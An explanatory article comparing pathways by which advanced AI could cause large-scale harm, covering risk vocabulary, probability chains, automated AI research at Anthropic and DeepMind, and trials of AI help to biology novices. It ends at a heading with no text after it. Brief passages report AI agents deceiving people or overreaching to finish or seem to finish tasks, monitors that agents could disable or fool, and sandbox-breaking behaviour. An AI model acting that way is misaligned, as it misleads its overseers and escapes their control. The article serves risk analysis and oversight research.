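# How advanced AI could cause large-scale harm: biological, cyber, loss-of-control, economic, political and epistemic pathways compared

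## What a risk pathway is

A risk pathway (some authors say risk vector or channel) is the sequence of steps that leads from an AI capability, meaning something an AI system can do, to a harm. General-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write software, summarise research, hold a conversation and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most uses are harmless or useful, but researchers, companies and governments study how the same systems could contribute to large-scale harms, such as an engineered epidemic, a long power cut, mass unemployment or a seizure of power.

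### Hazard, event, harm and risk

The vocabulary comes from safety engineering. Electropedia's entry *hazard* (2013) gives the standard definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm, and its examples include drowning and electric shock.

A garden swimming pool is a hazard from the day the owner fills it, even if nobody is ever hurt there. A toddler falling in is an event, a change in circumstances that releases the hazard, and the drowning is the harm. Electropedia's entry *risk* (2013) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The pathway is the sequence of steps that leads from the hazard to the harm. An adult leaves the gate unlatched and goes indoors, the toddler wanders to the edge and slips, and nobody reaches the water in time. Every step has to happen, so the whole sequence can be no more likely than its least likely step. Analysts call the most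 limiting step the bottleneck. A self-closing gate sharply reduces the risk without changing the hazard.

An AI model's ability to find flaws in software is dual-use, because defenders can use it to repair systems and attackers can use it to break into them. For that reason, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats a capability like this as the hazard. The event could be an attack on the controls of a power grid, and the harm would be the outage and its consequences. Along the pathway, an attacker gets access to the model, the model finds a flaw that the grid's operator has not fixed, the attacker sends unauthorised commands to the control system, and the power stays off long enough for the damage to spread.

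Definitions of "hazard" vary. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a hazard as an event or activity that could cause harm, which would make the attack the hazard and not the model. The distinction between hazard and risk matters more than which definition is used. A test showing that a model can find software flaws is evidence about a hazard, but it becomes evidence about risk only once someone has examined the other steps in the pathway.

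Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace have worked this way for decades, tracing the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core or lose a rocket. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, carry the method over to AI and split a pathway into six elements. In the grid example these would be:

1. a source, here the model's knowledge of code and its access to the internet;
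2. a hazard close to that source, such as a way around a security control;
3. intermediate steps, such as the unauthorised commands;
4. the mechanisms by which harm spreads or grows between steps;
5. a hazard close to the end, the failure of the grid;
6. the part of the world that suffers, here public infrastructure and the people who depend on it.

An analyst can work forwards from the capability, asking what it makes possible, which turns up harms nobody had thought of. Working backwards from the blackout, asking what would have to be true for it to occur, keeps the analysis tied to harms that could really happen. Wisakanto and colleagues also distinguish between direct pathways, where harm follows quickly from one act, and systemic ones, where many effects interact and slowly change how a society works. Their example of a systemic pathway is false information that wears away trust in institutions.

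Chin calls a risk catastrophic if it involves widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Other thresholds are lower, such as one used in a survey of experts, with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as examples. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reserves the term "existential risk" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. These include extinction and permanent dystopia, in which everyone might survive. So every existential risk is catastrophic, but a catastrophe that kills millions is not existential if the survivors can rebuild.

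### Six pathways

Six pathways take in much of what analysts of large-scale harm worry about:

- Biological: someone uses AI help to make and release a pathogen or toxin that sickens or kills many people.
- Cyber: an attacker uses AI to break into computer systems, and people lose data, money or services they depend on.
- Loss of control: an AI system acts against its operators, and people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it.
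- Economic: firms hand work to AI faster than new work appears, and people lose income and bargaining power.
- Political: a ruler, faction or company uses AI, for surveillance and censorship among other things, to take power or keep it.
- Epistemic: persuasive or false AI output, or the plain habit of leaning on AI, leaves people with worse beliefs and less able to judge for themselves.

These pathways differ in their causes as well as their subjects. The biological pathway requires a person who wants to hurt people, and the cyber pathway normally does too. The political pathway requires someone who wants power badly enough to take it from others, whether or not they think of that as harm. Loss of control requires an AI system whose behaviour conflicts with what its operators intend. The economic pathway requires neither such a person nor such a system, because the combined choices of firms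 can cause harm even when every firm acts lawfully and every model works as advertised. A propagandist can drive the epistemic pathway, but so can millions of people who have stopped checking whether claims are true.

Chin prefers "risk modelling" to the more familiar "threat modelling" because a threat suggests an adversary, and some of these pathways don't involve one.

The pathways overlap, however. An AI agent could in theory carry out a cyberattack with no human involved, as Chin points out, and this would closely resemble loss of control. Conversely, Bengio and colleagues note that a person could deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control. They also distinguish active loss of control, where a system evades or resists oversight, from passive loss of control, where people come to depend on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any resistance. Chin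 describes a gradual version in which generally capable AI displaces human labour and people eventually lose their autonomy. Nearly every step in that pathway is economic, although it ends in loss of control.

### Three ways of sorting AI risks

Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how things go wrong. Malicious use covers people who set out to cause harm, with sections on criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are failures of the system itself, and include both ordinary unreliability and loss of control. Systemic risks arise from widespread use across society, and the two that get sections are the labour market and human autonomy. (EU law uses "systemic risk" differently, for dangers specific to the most capable general-purpose models.)

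None of those eight sections is about political power. The omission may reflect scope more than a judgement about importance, because the 2026 edition narrowed its focus to risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capability. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) summarises the 2025 edition's longer list of systemic risks, which included market concentration, though that falls short of a seizure of political power.

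Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) sort risks much more finely in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database kept at MIT. They set out to collect every general framework of AI risks they could find, and by the March 2026 version they had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They did this partly because people used the same words for different things. "Privacy", for example, might refer to a model leaking its training data or to a citizen's freedom from government surveillance. They group the risks into seven domains with 24 subdomains: discrimination and toxicity (three subdomains), privacy and security (two), misinformation (two), malicious actors and misuse (three), human-computer interaction (two), socioeconomic and environmental harm (six), and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems (six). The average framework they reviewed covered only eight of the 24 subdomains.

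The scheme by Hendrycks and colleagues is older and now mainly of historical interest, but many later writers cite it. It sorts catastrophic AI risks by four kinds of cause. Malicious use is the intentional cause. The AI race is the structural cause, because competition pushes companies and states to deploy systems they would otherwise hold back. Organisational risks are accidental and can come from a leak or a weak safety culture. Rogue AIs, systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, are the internal cause.

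The six pathways fall into the three schemes roughly as follows.

| Pathway | Three categories (2026) | Subdomains of the MIT database | Four categories (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Malicious use | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Malicious use |
| Cyber | Malicious use | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | AI race, under cyberwarfare |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities | Rogue AIs; malicious use where someone releases an agent on purpose |
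| Economic | Systemic risks | Inequality and job quality; devaluation of human effort | AI race |
| Political | No section of its own | Power centralisation; disinformation and surveillance | Malicious use |
| Epistemic | All three | False information; loss of consensus reality; disinformation; overreliance; loss of agency | Malicious use |

Biological weapons and cyberattacks share a single subdomain in the MIT database, though they have little in common beyond an attacker. The epistemic pathway spans five subdomains and all three of the 2026 categories. Manipulation counts as malicious use, a model's fabrication of facts as a malfunction, and the erosion of critical thinking as a systemic risk. Organisational risk has no row because a careless laboratory makes several pathways more likely but is not itself a pathway. Much the same is true of two MIT subdomains, competitive dynamics and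 governance failure. Other subdomains, including discrimination, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems, fall outside the six pathways.

No one can sort risk pathways without overlap, because each pathway has a beginning, a middle and an end, and a scheme has to pick which of them to sort by. Hendrycks and colleagues sort by the beginning, but they also describe a chain that runs through three of their four categories. In it, a race leads a company to skimp on information security, which allows a model to leak, and someone with bad intentions gets hold of it. The MIT domains sort mostly by where the harm occurs, but one of them includes "dangerous capabilities", which come at the start of a pathway and can lead to harm through a malicious person, a misaligned system or a plain failure.

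A classification can assign every risk to exactly one category if it includes a residual category for those that don't fit elsewhere. Slattery and colleagues do this in a second scheme, which records whether a human or an AI causes each risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment. They attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. The remaining fifth or so are labelled "other", because the source was unclear or because the risk arose from people and AI systems interacting, which is not a marginal case. Wisakanto and colleagues instead let their categories overlap on purpose, because real risks are interconnected and strict boundaries would hide the connections. Their approach seems better for anyone trying to prevent harm, though overlapping categories can't be added up as if they were separate.

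### Questions for comparing pathways

We can describe any pathway by answering the same seven questions. The answers are more useful than a label such as "malicious use", which gives little information about how a harm unfolds or what would prevent it.

- Who acts? It may be a person who intends harm, an AI system, or a great many people who intend nothing of the sort.
- Which capability matters? Detailed knowledge of biology, skill at finding software flaws and the ability to plan over long periods are separate things. For the economic pathway, the relevant capability may be nothing more exotic than doing ordinary office work cheaply.
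- What else is needed? Capability alone is rarely enough. For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues list two further conditions: a tendency to use the capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the access and permissions to do damage.
- How fast does the harm come? Chin's comparison is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms helped wipe almost $1 trillion off US share values, and prices rebounded, all within half an hour. The collapse took minutes, but traders had spent years handing the market over to those algorithms.
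- How far does it reach? Chin separates harms that stay mostly with those involved from harms that spill over onto third parties, and places biological weapons in the first group. That is hard to accept for a contagious pathogen, whose victims need have no connection to the attacker, the target or the AI.
- Can it be undone? Share prices recovered within the half hour. The dead do not come back, and an existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition.
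- Where can it be stopped? Some measures work upstream, on the model and on who may use it, and others downstream, on the systems and people in harm's way. For biological weapons and cyberattacks Chin finds room for both. For the gradual, economic route to lost control, upstream measures are difficult, because the hazard is an AI system that is good at many tasks, and that is the product people want to buy.

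## How one capability reaches several kinds of harm

One example is a model that can find flaws in software and carry out long software tasks without help. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it said the model could find critical flaws, confirm they were real and repair them without human involvement. Help Net Security reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) that Google chose vetted defenders as the first users and promised them a version without the usual restrictions on cyber work.

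METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, uses the term "time horizon" for the length of task a model can manage. A model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take skilled professionals ten hours. According to METR figures cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

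Neither skill hurts anyone by itself. What else it takes to cause harm differs a great deal between pathways.

### Following the skill into six pathways

The cyber pathway is the shortest, because the model can do much of the technical work. An attack still requires someone with a motive, access to a model that will carry out the request, and a target with an unrepaired flaw. The pathway is easiest to break at the target, since defenders can run the same search, though this helps only if the flaws are then fixed. The security company Wiz uses Argon to scan critical public infrastructure and fixes what it finds free of charge. Google said the model had found a flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in hospital software used worldwide. Help Net Security noted that Google did not say whether anyone had patched it.

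Loss of control can happen without an attacker. It requires the harmful tendency and the permissions that Bengio and colleagues list, plus a failure of oversight. An agent that can get around a security control can do so on its own operator's systems. In a report on progress to June, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish, or to look as if they had finished. The motive to gain long-term power is currently missing, since METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain such power outside artificial scenarios.

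Oversight is harder to rely on. METR found that real monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, but they varied in quality and could fail if an agent disabled or fooled them. There is also a lot to monitor. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Its automatic monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in a month. Many of those may have been harmless, and the figure doesn't include harmful decisions the monitor missed.

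The economic pathway depends heavily on AI's ability to work unaided for long periods and hardly at all on its ability to find flaws. It also depends on wide adoption. Google's agents are rewriting more than 800,000 lines of the core of its Fuchsia operating system in a safer programming language, a job that would once have occupied a team of engineers. Few people lose their income when one company does this. Widespread harm requires thousands of firms to do the same, including in occupations well beyond software. The link between long unaided work and economic harm is weak in those occupations, because much of their work has no automatic check like testing whether code runs.

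The political pathway needs an actor who wants power and usually already has some, such as a government, an army or a very large company. A ruler could use the model to break into the phones of opponents and journalists, or to do technical work that human staff might refuse to do. An established state could therefore use it for surveillance fairly easily. Seizing power is much harder, because soldiers, officials and judges have to obey or stand aside, and skill with software gives little control over them.

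The same agent could set up and run thousands of websites and false accounts, or break into those of a real newspaper. But it would mislead people only if they saw the material and believed it. Persuasion is a separate capability, and a model can be excellent at code without it. Epistemic harm without a propagandist requires only that people widely adopt software agents that are usually right and get into the habit of trusting them.

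The connection to biological weapons is the weakest of the six. Software skill might help someone run the specialised programs that biologists use, or steal data from a laboratory. The attacker would still need biological knowledge, materials, equipment and practical skill. A model that is good at code may also know a lot of biology, but that is a separate capability and needs its own tests. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive numerical limits for both cyber and biological risk. They produced an illustrative calculation for cyber and concluded that the public evidence on biology was too thin to support one.

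An AI's ability to work for long periods without help matters in more of these pathways than its ability to find flaws. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires risk assessments to cover "cross-cutting capabilities", including agency, tool use and reasoning. A test aimed at a single harm could miss an improvement in any of these.

### Chains in which every step must succeed

The whole of a pathway is usually much less likely than any one step. For a cyberattack with several phases, Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities:

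P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Engineers call this an AND gate.

Suppose a pathway has four steps, each with a 0.5 probability of success. The whole sequence succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or one time in sixteen. If AI raises the probability of each step to 0.8, the probability for the whole sequence rises to about 0.41. Making each step 1.6 times as likely to succeed therefore makes the whole pathway more than six times as likely to succeed.

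The effect grows with the number of steps. One test that Anterola and colleagues draw on, a simulated attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps. An agent with a 90% chance of succeeding at each step would complete all 32 about 3% of the time, while an agent with a 98% chance would complete them about 52% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can often retry, but the arithmetic helps explain why a small gain in reliability can turn an agent that almost never finishes a long task into one that often does.

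Suppose instead that three steps each succeed with probability 0.5 and the fourth with probability 0.01. The pathway then succeeds with probability 0.00125, or once in 800 attempts. Making the first three steps certain would raise that only to 0.01. Raising only the fourth step to 0.5 would bring it to 0.0625, a fiftyfold increase.

A biological attack might require three planning steps followed by one step of laboratory work. An AI model could raise the success rate of the planning from one in eight to 100%, and a test of planning alone would show this improvement. But the attack as a whole would still fail 99 times in 100, because the laboratory work would. The test would be badly out of date if the next model could coach a novice through the laboratory work.

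A low chance of success per attempt is less reassuring for cyberattacks than for coups, because criminals can repeat a cheap cyberattack a thousand times, while coup plotters cannot make that many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.00125 chance of success, a thousand attempts would produce 1.25 successes on average.

An attacker can also complete some steps in more than one way. For example, they might get into a network by phishing (tricking someone into handing over access) or by exploiting a software flaw. Anterola and colleagues treat this as an OR gate, where the probability of getting in is one minus the probability that both methods fail. If each method works half the time, independently of the other, the attacker gets in 75% of the time. Repairing every software flaw would reduce that only to 50%, because phishing would still work half the time.

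### Harms that share a cause

Multiplying the average success rates of each step in an attack underestimates the chance that the whole attack succeeds, because an attacker skilled enough for the first step is more likely to manage the second. Different pathways to harm can be correlated in the same way if they depend on the same capability.

In an invented example, a new AI capability has a 0.3 probability of arriving within some period. Two harms, say a major cyberattack and an episode of lost control, each have a probability of 0.10 if it arrives and 0.01 if it doesn't. The two harms are independent once we know whether the capability has arrived.

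- The probability of each harm is (0.3 × 0.10) + (0.7 × 0.01) = 0.037.
- The probability of both is (0.3 × 0.10 × 0.10) + (0.7 × 0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0031.
- If the harms were independent, the probability of both would be 0.037 × 0.037 = 0.0014.

The shared cause makes the two harms more than twice as likely to occur together. The expected number of harms is 0.074 either way, but with a shared cause more of the risk lies in the worst cases. If six harms had these same probabilities, all six would occur together more than a hundred times as often as if they were independent, though still very rarely.

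If one harm occurs, that is evidence that the other is more likely, because both can result from the same capability. The probability that the capability has arrived rises from 0.3 to 0.81, and the probability of the other harm rises from 0.037 to 0.083. A large-scale cyberattack, for example, would be evidence of a higher risk of loss of control.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies between events. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their own model ignores correlation between the stages of an attack. Ignoring such dependencies makes little difference when the risk of a single pathway is estimated as a whole, but it can lead researchers to seriously underestimate the chance that emergency services, governments and AI companies will face several crises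 at once.

### Automated AI research

Much of AI research is software work. Researchers write code, run experiments and decide what to try next, so a model that can carry out long software tasks can help build its successor. People usually call it recursive self-improvement when each model helps build the next, though some reserve the term for AI that does the whole job without humans.

Anterola and colleagues treat automated AI research separately from cyber and biological misuse because it could worsen several kinds of harm, including loss of control and the concentration of power. In its March 2025 recommendations for US AI policy, METR similarly listed automated research among the capabilities that would amplify other risks.

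It acts on the other pathways mainly through time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons, and more computing power for the rest. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress while computing power grew as before, the time horizon would double about every 90 days instead of every 131. Skills that matter for an attack would arrive sooner, and so would skills that matter for defence. But hospitals would not install updates any faster, and parliaments would not pass laws any faster. Developers would also have less time to check each model before it began helping to build the next, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

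### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, provides the most detailed evidence on whether this is happening. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw test results for unreleased models and figures on training and computing power, and held about 15 interviews with staff.

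METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate depends partly on unreleased models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the previous estimate, which left out the newest unreleased model, was about 1.7.

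Showing that AI caused the speed-up is harder than showing that progress sped up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that these factors could not explain why it had lasted so long. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On the simplest reading, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

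Most of the help went to human researchers. Business Today reports that, by Anthropic's own measurements, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

Anthropic staff using the best internal model gave far higher figures, putting their own productivity gain at around twelvefold on average, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because making workers faster does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. A commenter on the forum thread *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more* explained that widening the tightest bottleneck speeds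 up work only until it reaches the next one. The staff could therefore be right about their coding even if the company sped up much less. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it twelve times faster while the other half is unchanged, the whole project finishes only about 1.8 times as fast.

Rodriguez summarises a lower estimate that the philosopher Toby Ord drew from the test scores. Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he estimates that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted.

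That reply is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR takes no payment from AI companies but gets free access to their models.

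METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to grade and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later progress look fast. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times. Some acceleration looks well supported, since there is some even on Ord's reading, but a precise doubling is much less certain. A few days later Anthropic said that it had crossed its own threshold for accelerated research, citing its expectations of future models as well as its current pace.

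### Google DeepMind's account

A month earlier, Google DeepMind said in its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), that AI had not significantly sped up the lab's research overall. The Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) gives the main figures: AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, and the share of code changes that staff handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. About 88% of changes therefore still needed human work. People also remained central to choosing research directions and designing experiments.

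DeepMind's internal index, built from 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The rate increased by about 30%, which matches the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. The change was not statistically significant, but six months of data could easily be too few to confirm a change of that size, so the result does not rule out an acceleration. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to greater investment and computing power.

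Google's executives have made bolder claims. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. In November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited self-improvement with driving the recent leap in its models' capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google had released three more models since Argon by then, so the laboratory's position may have changed. But an executive competing with rivals has reasons to sound bold, and a company writing a safety report has reasons to sound calm. An outside assessment of DeepMind, with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic, would be stronger evidence than another interview.

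## Biological weapons

Most worry about biological weapons is about pathogens that spread from person to person. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic prioritizes biological threats with pandemic potential. It considers chemical weapons less likely to cause a comparable catastrophe, because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to notice.

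A biological attack has roughly seven stages, and AI advice bears on them very unevenly.

| Stage | What AI advice might change | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Little, though an easier route may tempt more people to try | A motive |
| Knowledge | A great deal, by explaining methods and drawing scattered literature together | The judgement to notice a wrong answer |
| Materials | Some planning | Supplies, equipment and a place to work |
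| Laboratory work | Troubleshooting when a step fails | Practised hands |
| Release | Some planning | Someone to carry it out |
| Spread | Nothing for an existing pathogen, possibly something for a newly designed one | Control over an outbreak once it starts |
| Public-health response | Faster detection and treatment, since defenders have AI too | Staff, hospital beds and public trust |

Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that it disrupted on its AI services between December 2025 and August 2026. Actual attacks with chemical or biological weapons have been rare and have caused limited casualties.

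### Known agents and new ones

Anthropic has separate capability thresholds for AI help with known weapons and with new ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons. With a CB-2 model, a moderately well-funded group that has specialists' help could cause far more damage than COVID-19 did.

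Researchers can test the novice case fairly directly because novices are easy to recruit, the procedures already exist, and a laboratory can check whether someone has completed a harmless version of them. Tests involving new agents have none of these advantages. A researcher who co-authored the main novice trial explains in a post for METR (2026) that expert teams are hard to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and such studies need closer oversight because the work itself could be dangerous.

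Non-experts and experts also call for different safeguards. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a filter that reliably blocks certain topics could stop the project even if an occasional answer slips through. Experts need less help, and their questions look much like those of scientists working on vaccines. A filter strict enough to stop them would also block a lot of medical work, so the remaining option is to vet users. Anthropic uses both filters and vetting. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the public version of its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Organisations can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser restrictions.

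Many plausible attackers have skills somewhere between a novice's and an expert's. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Earlier laboratory trials of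 this kind had ten participants or fewer.

Participants received safety training and four hours of practice with AI, but no biology instruction. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could retry as often as they liked. Three of the five tasks, growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The other two tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring RNA. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

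Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half, so it isn't evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

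Apart from the main result, there were signs that AI helped modestly. In the AI group 69% managed to grow cells, against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. Some benefit therefore looks more likely than none, and a very large one looks unlikely, at least for the models and participants in this study.

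### Why the same models beat specialists on paper

Models of the same period did far better on written tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 44% on questions about fixing failed biology experiments, while the best models as of October 2025 scored almost 90% higher. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the Boston trial, outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

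AI also helps novices with biology tasks that don't involve lab work. In another AISI study, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a trial in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as an internet-only group on biology tasks done entirely at a computer.

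These results are consistent with the trial. Specialists write the test questions, and a well-posed question already contains much of the expertise. The specialist has noticed that the experiment failed, picked out the relevant symptoms and described them in the right terms. A novice at the bench may not know that anything is wrong, and can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one. The novice must also complete a long series of steps, whereas a test-taker answers one question at a time.

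Some of what novices lacked is hard to put into text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment.

The models also made mistakes, frequently giving incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task. AISI found the same weakness in its own tests, where models could retrieve the pieces of a DNA construct but struggled to put them in the right order. So part of the gap between performance on paper and in the laboratory came from the models' errors rather than from people's lack of laboratory skill.

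AISI's own laboratory studies sound more worrying. AISI reports that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success in the cell-growing task. AISI gives no figures for its studies, and heavy users may have been more determined to begin with, so the Boston trial deserves more weight for now.

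### What mid-2025 models show about late 2026

About one in fifteen novices in the trial's internet-only group completed the core tasks, and that result should remain a useful baseline for future trials. The result for the AI group is already out of date. Better models could fix the wrong DNA sequences even if novices' manual skills didn't improve. People are also getting more used to AI; in the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong.

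Reassuring results from trials of written attack planning can quickly become outdated. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the human studies so far, including two from 2024 that found no significant benefit from AI. A year later, in a trial run by Anthropic, people with an unrestricted version of Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on a two-day planning exercise, against 25% for people with only the internet (a 2.53-fold uplift). Every plan still contained critical failures. The studies also differ in design, so better models may not explain the whole change.

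No completed laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public. The closest thing is an exercise that the AI company Reflection describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), in which novices planned on paper how to reconstruct a virus. Reflection tested whether its Beam model helped them more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and concluded that neither helped materially. That conclusion is too strong. The sample was small, one participant was an extreme outlier, and the result was not statistically significant, so the exercise could easily have missed a real effect. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

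Trials lag more because they are slow than because they are expensive. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of building a leading biology test, but it took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The METR post recommends regular trials, perhaps twice a year, to check whether results from the quicker written tests still mean what people think they mean.

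### Anthropic's judgements in 2026

In February, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons as very low but not negligible, after taking its safeguards into account. It rated the risk from new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet help well-resourced groups develop new weapons.

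That had changed by June, when Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On May 26, the company had revised the threshold for new weapons to track the threat better, according to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This makes earlier and later verdicts harder to compare. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gave the same verdict, with some uncertainty.

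Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from the tests behind it. Experts used the model on research scenarios, including one on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were.

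So the model saves experts a lot of time, and Anthropic's case that it falls short of CB-2 rests on the model's poor judgement. MCNAIR, reviewing the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that most of the determination depended on human-run exercises exposing such failures. Mowshowitz agrees with the November decision but wants to know what score would have changed it, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. Both criticisms seem fair. If a company doesn't say beforehand what result would count as crossing a threshold, outsiders can't tell whether it judged the result carefully or chose the conclusion that suited it.

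### Is practical skill the bottleneck?

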